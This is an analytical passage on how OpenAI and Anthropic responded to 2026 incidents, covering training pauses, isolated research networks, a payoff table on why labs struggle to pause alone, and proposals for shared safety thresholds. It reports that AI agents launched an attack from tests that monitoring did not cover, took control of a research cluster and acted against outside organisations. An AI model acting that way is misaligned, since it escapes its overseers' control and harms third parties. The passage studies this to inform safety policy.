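The delays may have been a greater burden. In its first description of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for a more secure environment. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first, so the security conditions had delayed some of the research meant to make models safer. The company also moved staff from other work to security and alignment, and in the autumn it held back the release of GPT-6.1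 Astra, although the product plan was finished. Outsiders can see that the model isn't on sale, but they can't check the other disruptions, and OpenAI benefits if the public believes it has made sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic also changed its practices in August, after its own models had acted against outside organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pause was broader, covering all RL on the latest models meant for release. A selective pause interrupts less training, but the developer has to know which environments are risky, and OpenAI's July attack came from tests that its monitoring didn't cover. OpenAI had also taken its frontier training offline by October, whereas Anthropic doubted in May that isolated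 research networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's project differs from OpenAI's in that it would also isolate the researchers' own work.

Competition makes longer pauses difficult. Suppose two laboratories face a common risk, and a pause by either one reduces that risk by an amount worth 3 to each of them. A laboratory that pauses loses 2 from the delay, and another 4 if its rival keeps training. The table shows what the first laboratory gains or loses.

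| | Rival trains | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory trains | 0 | 7 |
| First laboratory pauses | −3 | 4 |

The first laboratory does better by training, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both keep training and get 0, although each would get 4 if both paused.

OpenAI nevertheless paused alone, perhaps because the agents had gained control of one of its own research clusters, so a pause also protected the company itself. If that protection is worth another 5 in the same model, pausing becomes the better choice in both columns. But this kind of motive lasts only until the company considers its own systems secure, which may be well before the risk to everyone else has gone.

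Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September OpenAI called for international standards that would define good evidence and a minimum level of rigour for safeguards, partly to solve collective action problems. In a post on 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back on its own can fall behind, and said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.
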